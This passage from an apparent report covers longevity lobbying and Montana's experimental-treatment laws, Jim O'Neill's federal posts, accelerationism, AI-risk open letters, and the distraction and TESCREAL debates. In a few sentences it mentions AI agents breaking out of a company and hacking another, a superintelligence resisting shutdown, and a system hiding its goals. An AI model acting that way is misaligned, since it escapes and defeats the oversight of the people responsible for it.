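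The SENS Research Foundation, a Californian charity, similarly changed how it presented itself. SENS stood for "strategies for engineered negligible senescence", meaning that doctors would repair the damage of ageing often enough to stop people growing frailer. One such repair is to remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and inflame the tissue around them. Food Processing's *Jim O'Neill Sworn in as Deputy Secretary of Health and Human Services* describes the same research as regenerative medicine for Alzheimer's, cancer and heart disease. But Humanity+ told its own supporters in *US Department of Health & Human Services* that it is best to "attack aging itself".

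There is a good medical argument for the more ambitious aim of treating ageing itself. A cure for all cancers would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because many of the people it saved would soon die of something else. But the FDA approves drugs for particular diseases and does not count ageing as one, so a company with a drug against ageing has to test it on a disease such as arthritis. Politicians also have an incentive to focus on particular diseases, since they can vote for Alzheimer's research without taking a position on whether people should live to 200. The narrower aim wins more allies, but their support does not extend to the rest of the transhumanist programme.

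The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI) lobbies for this narrower aim. Dylan Livingston founded it in 2021 as a 501(c)(4), so it can lobby without a fixed limit. It helped set up a group of members of Congress interested in the science of ageing, but its clearest results are in Montana.

### Montana's laws on experimental treatments

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, and the later phases test whether the drug works. Most drugs that pass phase I never reach the market. "Right to try" laws let patients take a drug after phase I without the FDA's permission. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, began campaigning for these laws in about 2014, and most states had one by the time Congress passed a federal version in 2018.

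*Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase*, an article from the longevity news site Lifespan.io, sets out how Montana went further than the rest.

| Year | Measure | Who could get an experimental drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First Montana act | Terminally ill patients, if the drug was still in an FDA-approved trial |
| 2018 | Federal Right to Try Act | Patients with life-threatening conditions who had run out of approved treatments and could not join a trial |
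| 2023 | Senate Bill 422 | Any patient who had "considered all" approved options |
| 2025 | Senate Bill 535 | Any patient who had "evaluated other" approved options, at a licensed clinic |

The 2023 bill passed the House 81 to 19 and the Senate 38 to 12. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' powers against the federal government, exaggerated when it celebrated the bill for removing every condition on eligibility. Montana Code Annotated's *Patient requirements* (2025) lists four conditions: the patient must evaluate approved treatments, get a recommendation from a treating health care provider, give informed consent, and have the provider confirm all this in writing. None of these requires a diagnosis, so a healthy 50-year-old who wants to age more slowly can qualify.

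The 2023 law had little practical use because nobody knew who would be liable if a patient was harmed, or how a clinic could charge. Senate Bill 535 created a licence for "experimental treatment centers" to solve this, but it was much harder to pass than the 2023 law. According to *Morals in medicine* (2025), a report by the local news site The Electric, the bill failed its final House vote before members revived it and passed it by a single vote.

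The state's final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) sets out the main safeguards:

- A review board of at least five people, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who understands outcome data, must approve each treatment. None of them may have an interest in the clinic.
- The clinic must report any death or other serious harm to the state within five days.
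- The board must publish a yearly summary of treatments, results and serious harms.

The department rejected requests to make clinics give patients information about the phase I trial, to hold all clinics to hospital standards, and to ban treatment outside the clinic. It said such a ban would exclude rural patients. It also accepted a change from "and" to "or" in the draft, so a patient's file must now record either a diagnosis or a desired health outcome, rather than both. This could allow clinics to treat customers who have a health goal but no illness.

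### Who was behind the laws, and who has used them

Gizmodo reported that longevity advocates heavily supported both bills. Niklas Anzinger, a longevity investor who runs a residential community in Honduras with its own gene therapy clinic, told Lifespan.io that the longevity community's wishes had "strongly influenced" the rules. He has an interest in saying so, but some provisions are hard to explain any other way. The law does not require a diagnosis, which helps people who want to treat ageing but is unnecessary for people with rare cancers. It also lets clinics arrange payment in digital currencies, which is unusual in a health bill but familiar in Anzinger's circle. The general idea came from the Goldwater Institute, and the longevity lobby was probably responsible for extending it to healthy people.

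Anzinger's organisation, Infinita, also launched the first review board. Its five members include Matt Kaeberlein, a respected researcher on ageing who has often criticised reckless longevity clinics, and Jamie Justice of the XPRIZE foundation, who has promised to step aside when a treatment comes from a group competing for the foundation's longevity prize. Her promise matters because the strict ban on conflicts of interest covers the clinics, while interests in drug companies fall under looser professional standards.

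No clinic had opened when the rules took effect, and Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, expected the first around the end of the year. Companies pay $12,500 for a review and can then set their own price. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) shows that one drug had won approval by early September, and that Anzinger expected at least ten applications over the following year. The approval came almost three years after the law was opened to every patient.

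### Arguments over the Montana model

Kaeberlein defends the system by arguing that people already fly abroad for unproven treatments or buy them from unlicensed practitioners, and that a licensed clinic with a doctor, a review board and a duty to report harm would be safer. This is persuasive for patients who would otherwise have done either. But a legal clinic advertising in an American state will also attract some patients who would otherwise have gone without these treatments, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

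Phase I trials also offer weak protection because, as Hamzelou notes, they can involve as few as ten healthy people. If a drug seriously harmed one user in 20, a trial of ten people would miss the problem 60% of the time. The clinics' records will reveal common injuries, but they are unlikely to show whether a longevity drug works, since there is no comparison group and healthy 50-year-olds usually live for decades. Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of unproven therapies, called it "highly irresponsible" to present the law mainly as help for desperate patients.

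Techno-progressives would ask who can afford the treatments. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025) requires each clinic to spend 2% of its annual profits on helping poorer patients, as part of a "health freedom and access requirement". A clinic that treated 100 people at $40,000 each and made a profit of $1 million would owe $20,000, half the price of one treatment.

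Federal law may be the biggest obstacle. The lawyer Kyle Faget, in McDermott's *Kyle Faget discusses Montana's post-Phase I drug access law* (2026), notes that federal programmes let manufacturers recover only their direct costs, while Montana lets them make a profit. Approval by a Montana board gives a drug no federal status. Marginal Revolution's *Montana Bucks the FDA, Establishes Biotech and Longevity Hub* (2025) describes the clinics as offering drugs made within the state, presumably because the FDA's power depends on trade between states. This gives the clinics little legal protection. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's authority over a Colorado clinic's stem-cell treatment, partly because one ingredient had come from outside the state.

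So the system depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene. Companies also have to consider what happens to their normal FDA application if a patient in Montana dies. Mondaq's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways To Access Experimental Treatments?* lists such bad publicity as a risk and earlier income as an attraction. A company with an excellent drug has more to lose than one whose drug would probably fail in later trials, so Montana could end up with the weaker drugs.

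### Jim O'Neill's appointment

Longevity campaigners hoped for more from the federal government after Donald Trump chose Jim O'Neill as deputy secretary of health. O'Neill had worked in the department from 2002 to 2008. He then managed investments and ran a foundation for Peter Thiel, an early donor to the Singularity Institute, and later became chief executive of the SENS Research Foundation. *The new head of the CDC has no training in medicine* (Perrone, 2025) reports that he also once helped Thiel with a plan for floating islands outside US territory.

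In a 2014 speech O'Neill had argued that the FDA should approve drugs once they were shown to be safe. "Let's prove efficacy after they've been legalized," he said, as quoted in Sizzltek wiki's *Jim O'Neill (investor)*. Montana now does something close to this. Livingston told Hamzelou that O'Neill was "kind of one of us" (*Meet Jim O'Neill, the longevity enthusiast*, 2025). Humanity+ hoped he would use the post to make slowing or stopping ageing a top national goal.

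The Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 43, and he took office on 9 June 2025. At the end of August he also became acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed its head, Susan Monarez. She told Congress that she had lost her job for resisting pressure from Kennedy. O'Neill is best known for his time at the CDC, where in January 2026 he signed a decision that cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which the agency recommends vaccinating every child. He left both jobs on 13 February 2026, in what the Washington Examiner's *Acting CDC director, a top deputy to RFK Jr. at HHS* (2026) describes as a shake-up before the midterms.

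His record on ageing is much shorter. Shortly before leaving, he spoke of plans for more longevity research at ARPA-H, the government's agency for ambitious medical projects, but its main programme on ageing dated from the Biden administration. He could not have carried out his 2014 proposal alone, because since 1962 Congress has required proof that drugs work. While he was in office, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Institutes of Health, which pay for most American research on ageing, by about 40%, but Congress refused.

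The title of Breindl's *Aging researchers see no cause for joy as O'Neill helms CDC* (2025) indicates that researchers had expected some of this. O'Neill's vaccine decisions were Kennedy's policy, and no transhumanist organisation had asked for them.

Trump nominated O'Neill in March 2026 to lead the National Science Foundation. The nomination stalled for months, and two Democratic senators then objected that the committee planned to vote without a public hearing, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*. On 18 November the committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, dropped the vote. FedScoop's *Senate panel drops vote on Trump's pick to head National Science Foundation* quotes him as saying that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science" at the CDC. The White House said it had not withdrawn the nomination.

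O'Neill's appointment is poor evidence of the movement's influence, because he would very likely have got the job without help from longevity groups. He had six years' experience in the department and a powerful patron in Thiel, and Trump's advisers had already considered him for the FDA in 2016.

### Accelerationism

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible with little regulation. The current movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022 as an answer to effective altruism. Its main founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". He starts from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use up more energy. He sees life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and believes a civilisation that uses more energy and produces more intelligence is following the direction of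 the universe. He argues that attempts to hold AI back will fail or hand control of it to a few governments and companies.

The last claim doesn't depend on the physics, and critics of AI regulation take it up most often. The physics can't support the conclusion anyway. Even if matter does tend to form systems that use more energy, that gives nobody a reason to help it along, just as nobody has a reason to start forest fires because they use up energy efficiently.

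Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued that technology is the main source of growth, that free markets are the best way to produce it, and that the two together keep making people richer. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and compared preventing AI that would have saved those lives to murder. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle among the ideas that he said demoralise society.

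Both men have acknowledged the influence of ideas the extropians drew on, though not always of the extropians themselves. Verdon named his computer-chip company Extropic. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Ray Kurzweil, Friedrich Hayek and Verdon's pseudonym. He relies on Hayek's case against central planning, on which Max More had based the free-market principle in the early Principles of Extropy.

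Verdon and Andreessen depart from More in different ways. More's philosophy was about individuals who choose what to become and hope to live to enjoy it. In his founding statement of e/acc, Verdon professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and contrasts e/acc with transhumanism on this point. If machines replaced people and spread through the galaxy, the e/acc programme would have succeeded, even though extropians who had hoped to live for centuries would not have survived. Andreessen insists that technology should serve people, but his manifesto is about economic growth and contains little about changing the body or the mind. His views on markets and risk are closer to More's 1996 principles than to the softer 2003 version.

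### The reply from transhumanists who fear AI

Many of the people who most fear AI still want what the extropians wanted, so they can't dismiss the harm delay would do. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would mean losing 60 million people, or 0.75% of the eight billion alive. The pause would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Andreessen, who calls delay a form of murder, replies that the risk is close to zero because AI is software that people build and has no desires of its own. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a disaster is.

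Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 that included future generations, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 working paper, he counted only people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since ageing will kill these people anyway, and found much less reason to wait. The second result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants both a long halt and a cure for ageing in their own lifetime.

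Yudkowsky accepts that discomfort. He would halt AI and use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. He once expected superintelligence to provide this enhancement, but now wants the enhancement first. Vitalik Buterin, a donor to both longevity research and FLI, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with a plan he called d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, ahead of those that make attacks easier. This resembles Bostrom's old proposal to change the order in which technologies arrive, and has the same weakness. Someone must decide which technologies are defensive, which is hard when a program that finds flaws in software can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first.

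### Which route changed a rule or a budget

Only the longevity lobby got a rule it had asked for. It chose a small state where a libertarian campaign had already made the idea familiar, and its request cost taxpayers little. The lobby needed to persuade only a majority of 150 legislators, while the parties had to persuade a large share of voters. Even so, it won the 2025 House vote with only one vote to spare. O'Neill had far more power than any of these campaigners, but he used it mainly for his superior's priorities.

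The manifesto's influence is harder to judge. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, as accelerationists wanted, but he had promised to do so in December 2023, before Andreessen endorsed him. By 2025 Andreessen was also a donor and an informal adviser to Trump. His firm has since helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future. Donations and personal access probably influenced policy more than the essay, which mainly gave people who already opposed regulation a common language.

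None of the four routes secured a significant increase in public spending on human enhancement or ageing research. Congress would have to approve such an increase every year, and a 501(c)(4) with one success in Montana is far from having the influence to win those votes.

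## Open letters and the dispute over extinction risk, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, AI-risk groups mostly tried to persuade researchers, donors and officials. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave them a far larger audience, which they reached through open letters. Three of the four best-known letters came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had run the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, and the fourth came from the Center for AI Safety. The letters made human extinction an ordinary topic in news about AI. They also started a public dispute with AI ethics researchers, who thought talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

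### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The pause had to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and governments should impose it if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computer clusters, and legal liability for harm. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

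A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The list eventually passed 31,000 names. The early totals were unreliable because anyone could fill in the form, and someone else entered the name of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had not signed.

No laboratory paused. Musk had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and he had registered a competitor, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared. In April, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the letter probably wasn't the reason, since he also said it lacked technical detail. In December, Google announced Gemini and claimed that its largest version beat GPT-4.

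In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered FLI's letter with one of their own. They found parts of FLI's text alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they called for a world summit. They had been working on the law long before FLI wrote, so their reply is evidence that the letter reached them, but not that it changed the law.

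Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, interviewed early expert signers of the pause letter who agreed to talk about why they had signed. In "Why They're Worried" (2023), they reported that relatively few expected AI to threaten humanity soon. A more common worry was that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing one another too fast for anyone to check the results. Many doubted that a pause would happen and signed to start a debate. Those who agreed to an interview may differ from the other signers, so the study can't show what share of all signers feared extinction, but it does show that a signature is poor evidence of that fear. People could sign because of other concerns in the letter, which raised propaganda and lost jobs before it mentioned losing control of civilisation.

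### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signature by email or in person. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

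The organisers asked for no law or other action. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge". Suppose half the researchers in a department privately fear AI, but each believes the others would laugh. None of them speaks, so each goes on believing it. A public list of respected names ends the silence, because everyone can see that others are worried and that everyone else has seen it too. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the same hope in political terms, as moving the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

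In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction risk aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. This was the clearest sign of the sentence's success. She had no tie to the center, so her use of the sentence is good evidence that its wording had spread.

Others were suspicious of the signers from industry. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product might end the world also suggests that the product is very powerful, and it gives up nothing by signing. This is a reasonable doubt about Altman, but it doesn't apply to Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, or to the many professors who had no AI product to sell.

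### A ban on superintelligence

FLI's next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, was more demanding. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

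The newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total above 50,000, and it later passed 134,000. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signers as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The three chief executives who had signed the sentence on extinction had not signed at the launch.

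A poll that FLI published alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current, mostly unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100%, and so counted everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

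The statement's scope also depends on the definition of superintelligence. FLI's press release defines it as a system that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the text accompanying the statement requires it to do so by a wide margin at "essentially all" of them. A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, law and programming but could not run a kitchen or raise a child might meet the first definition but not the second.

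### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The latest text came from a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes about 90 people who did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Church leaders sat next to trade unionists, and left-wing Democrats next to supporters of Trump. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry, because its staff had seen companies dominate other meetings. (Employees of AI companies have published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier".)

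The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. It repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word, but most of the principles concern products that people already use. The declaration calls for companies to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them, label AI-generated material, and not exploit children's emotional attachment. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Scripps News reported in September 2026 that more than a million people had signed.

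The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would choose the opposing statement, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

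By September, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were both calling for stronger safeguards, including a role for government. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, thought the companies had changed their minds because a group of AI agents had broken out of one company and hacked into another, not because of the declaration.

| Text | Organiser | Demand | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
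| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 31,000, including Musk and Bengio | No pause; wide coverage and a reply from European legislators |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including three heads of AI companies | Officials took up its wording |
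| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Over 134,000, from left and right | No prohibition; FLI repeated the demand in 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | FLI | 33 principles on control, children, power and liability | Over a million, with unions and churches | Too recent to judge |

### Why a short text attracts more support

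Each extra demand gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose 1,000 experts read a letter with five demands, 80% of them support each demand, and nobody signs without accepting all five. If their opinions on the five are unrelated, only about 330 will sign (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), compared with 800 for a letter with just one of the demands. In practice, people who support one demand are more likely to support the others, so the loss is smaller, but the pause letter had about a dozen demands.

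The Pro-Human Declaration has the longest text and the most signatures, which seems to contradict this. But its signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so someone who objects to one of the 33 can still sign. The participants in New Orleans had also removed most of the controversy in advance, and according to Nguyen, 94% of them supported even the least popular principle. Signature totals also depend on publicity and how long a list stays open, so they are a poor way to compare the four texts.

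The demands a text makes on its signatories matter as well as its length. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of their companies, but not the letter, which would have stopped their training runs.

People who sign a short statement may not agree on what they want. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the 2025 statement on these grounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes Ball's argument and the replies to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought that a real ban would require a global body with almost unchecked power, and that few people would sign a text that said so. He also asked how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if the ban stopped them from experimenting with systems close to it.

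Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to police. Tegmark's example shows that a movement can begin without a draft law, but it doesn't help interpret the signatures, because people who signed the same sentence may want opposite things from a government. Stuart Russell, who signed, called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signer might want the largest data centres closed.

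A detailed demand can also cause problems years after it is made. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to claim that anyone who worries about AI wants to halt it immediately.

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

FLI had supported the pause letter with a list of research that included both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days the authors of the second, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They wanted regulators to deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and using other people's data, instead of with imagined digital minds. Their objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction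 argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Talent, money and political attention are limited.
2. AI already harms people, and those with the least power suffer most. Extinction by AI is speculative.
3. Whatever goes to preventing extinction is therefore lost to people who need help now.
4. Companies benefit, because rules for future systems leave their present products alone.

Statements by prominent people on the other side have made the objection easier to believe. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Hinton's view that machines more intelligent than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Either man could rank the threats correctly and still agree that both need work, though that would be little comfort to someone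 wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that the scarcity is an illusion, since many technical problems matter for both present and future systems. A method that reveals why a bank's software rejects certain applicants might also reveal that a more advanced system was hiding its goals. This is a good answer for some research, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon still has to choose which risks to discuss.

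Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 safety papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an everyday engineering problem. They argue that presenting safety as a matter of preventing extinction drives away people who work on such problems and leads those who doubt the prediction to resist safety measures. Their search included the word "robust", which was likely to bring up papers on noisy data. Silva and Oduro defined safety much more narrowly but also found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Kasirzadeh had herself signed the sentence on extinction, so her complaint is about emphasis, not whether the risk exists.

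### Testing the objection

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one part of the distraction argument in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or described benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

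In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants in all groups were more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Because the experiment assigned headlines at random and had a large sample, it is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people worry less about other problems.

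The experiments can't settle the rest of the objection. A reader can worry about a second thing without worrying less about the first, but a legislator with ten hearings to schedule can give one to an issue only by taking it from another. A foundation with $10 million to spend faces the same trade-off. A single set of headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

The evidence on funders and legislators is more mixed. In November 2023, six months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms such as threats to workers' and civil rights. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. But when Britain held a summit on AI safety the same week as the pledge, more than 100 unions, charities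 and experts complained in an open letter that the government had shut out the people AI was most likely to harm.

Ethics research has not clearly lost ground either. Silva and Oduro's counts imply that ethics grew from 4.6% of papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, while safety grew much faster. But at the main machine-learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Ethics might have grown faster everywhere without competition from safety, but nobody can measure that. The objection is most convincing for particular events with few seats, such as the British summit, and least convincing for public opinion.

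### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader attack in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a singularity and want to bring it about safely. Modern cosmists hope that minds will merge with machines and spread through space. "Rationalism" here means the community around the website LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. The argument has three main premises:

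1. These movements share people, money and ideas, and today's efforts to build human-level AI and make it safe grew out of them.
2. They inherited the aims of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling heredity. Early eugenicists relied on sterilisation and immigration controls. Gebru and Torres think a second wave relies on genetic technology and individual choice but still ranks people by intelligence.
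3. The promise of a machine-made paradise, and the fear of a machine-made apocalypse, both make general AI look like the most important project in the world. People build it in haste, and workers, artists and marginalised groups pay for it now.

They conclude that developers should build systems for specific purposes instead. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because its proper use is clear, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a machine that is supposed to do everything. This last point is strong, and it doesn't depend on any link to transhumanism.

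Good evidence supports the first premise. Julian Huxley, who suggested the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg all posted to the extropians' email list. Supporters of the second premise often cite the racist email that Bostrom sent to that list in 1996.

In his January 2023 apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He wrote that he did not support eugenics as people usually understand the term, but that he would leave it to experts to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Many readers thought this second statement spoiled the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in that movement, condemned his words as reprehensible.

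Bostrom's published work bears more directly on the premise than the email, which is evidence of his own views at 23. In a 2002 paper on existential risk, he discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because clever people have fewer children, though he thought genetic engineering would arrive before this mattered. In 2014, he and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points. They were discussing parents' choices rather than state compulsion, but Gebru and Torres use "the second wave" to mean an interest in breeding for intelligence.

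### Replies, and a test on five organisations

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but his methods still work. If a superintelligence would resist being switched off, it would do so whatever Huxley believed. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are criticising a project's values as well as its predictions, and history helps to explain values. But the reply is decisive against anyone who uses the lineage to dismiss the risk.

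Another reply is that the seven groups covered by the acronym TESCREAL disagree with one another. James Hughes of the IEET and the researcher Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Accelerationists and people who want to halt AI certainly oppose each other. Gebru and Torres regard this as a dispute within one movement, because both sides expect superintelligence to transform humanity and differ mainly on how to reach it safely.

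How well the argument works depends on the organisation.

- The Future of Humanity Institute fits best. Its founder was a transhumanist, its first large project was on human enhancement, and he wrote about selecting embryos.
- MIRI fits the first premise and part of the second, since Yudkowsky still wants to make people more intelligent. It fits the third badly. MIRI now asks governments to stop the race that Gebru and Torres blame on it, though its early work did help to interest people in building such machines.
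- The IEET is openly transhumanist, but it wants public control of technology and equal access to it. It has also been far too small to divert much money or policy from present harms.
- The Center for AI Safety has taken money from effective altruists, but many signers of its sentence don't share their philosophy. One was the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wrote *Enough* (2003), a book against engineering human genes.
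- FLI came out of the same circles, and in January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that it had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right newspaper. Tegmark said that FLI had withdrawn the offer once it learned of the paper's views. This was poor checking, not evidence of a eugenic programme. FLI's own 2026 declaration criticises "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and it opposes legal personhood for AI, which puts it at odds with transhumanists who want rights for artificial minds.

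The second premise also depends on the definition of eugenics. A definition that covers every attempt to influence a child's genes includes a couple who screen embryos for a fatal disease, and few people would condemn them. The Transhumanist Declaration leaves such decisions to individuals, so it does not count as eugenics if the term requires compulsion. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they object to treating IQ as a measure of human worth.

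Silva and Oduro offer some support for the third premise. Most AI companies' safety frameworks set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal in many countries while a runaway AI is not, but those laws are hard to enforce if nobody measures discrimination.

### How separate the two camps are

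Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics camp. They also traced chains of co-authors between the two. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

A central point of the study is how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing papers with many others, as happens in many fields. The gap between the camps also looks narrower when measured by vocabulary. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, though a single paper could be enough to qualify someone. The study doesn't cover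 political alliances or links between people who read and cite each other without writing together.

Those alliances have grown. The front page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI beside the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for civil rights in AI policy, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, signed as an individual. Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She expects lawmakers to take more notice of a coalition of unions and churches than of teachers alone.

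The front page lists neither AI Now nor DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The declaration covers children, privacy, monopoly and liability, but none of its 33 principles mentions discrimination or race, the subject on which AI ethics built much of its reputation. A coalition that runs from progressive Democrats to Steve Bannon would probably have struggled to agree on such a principle.

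## AI-risk groups in lawmaking and elections, 2023 to 2026

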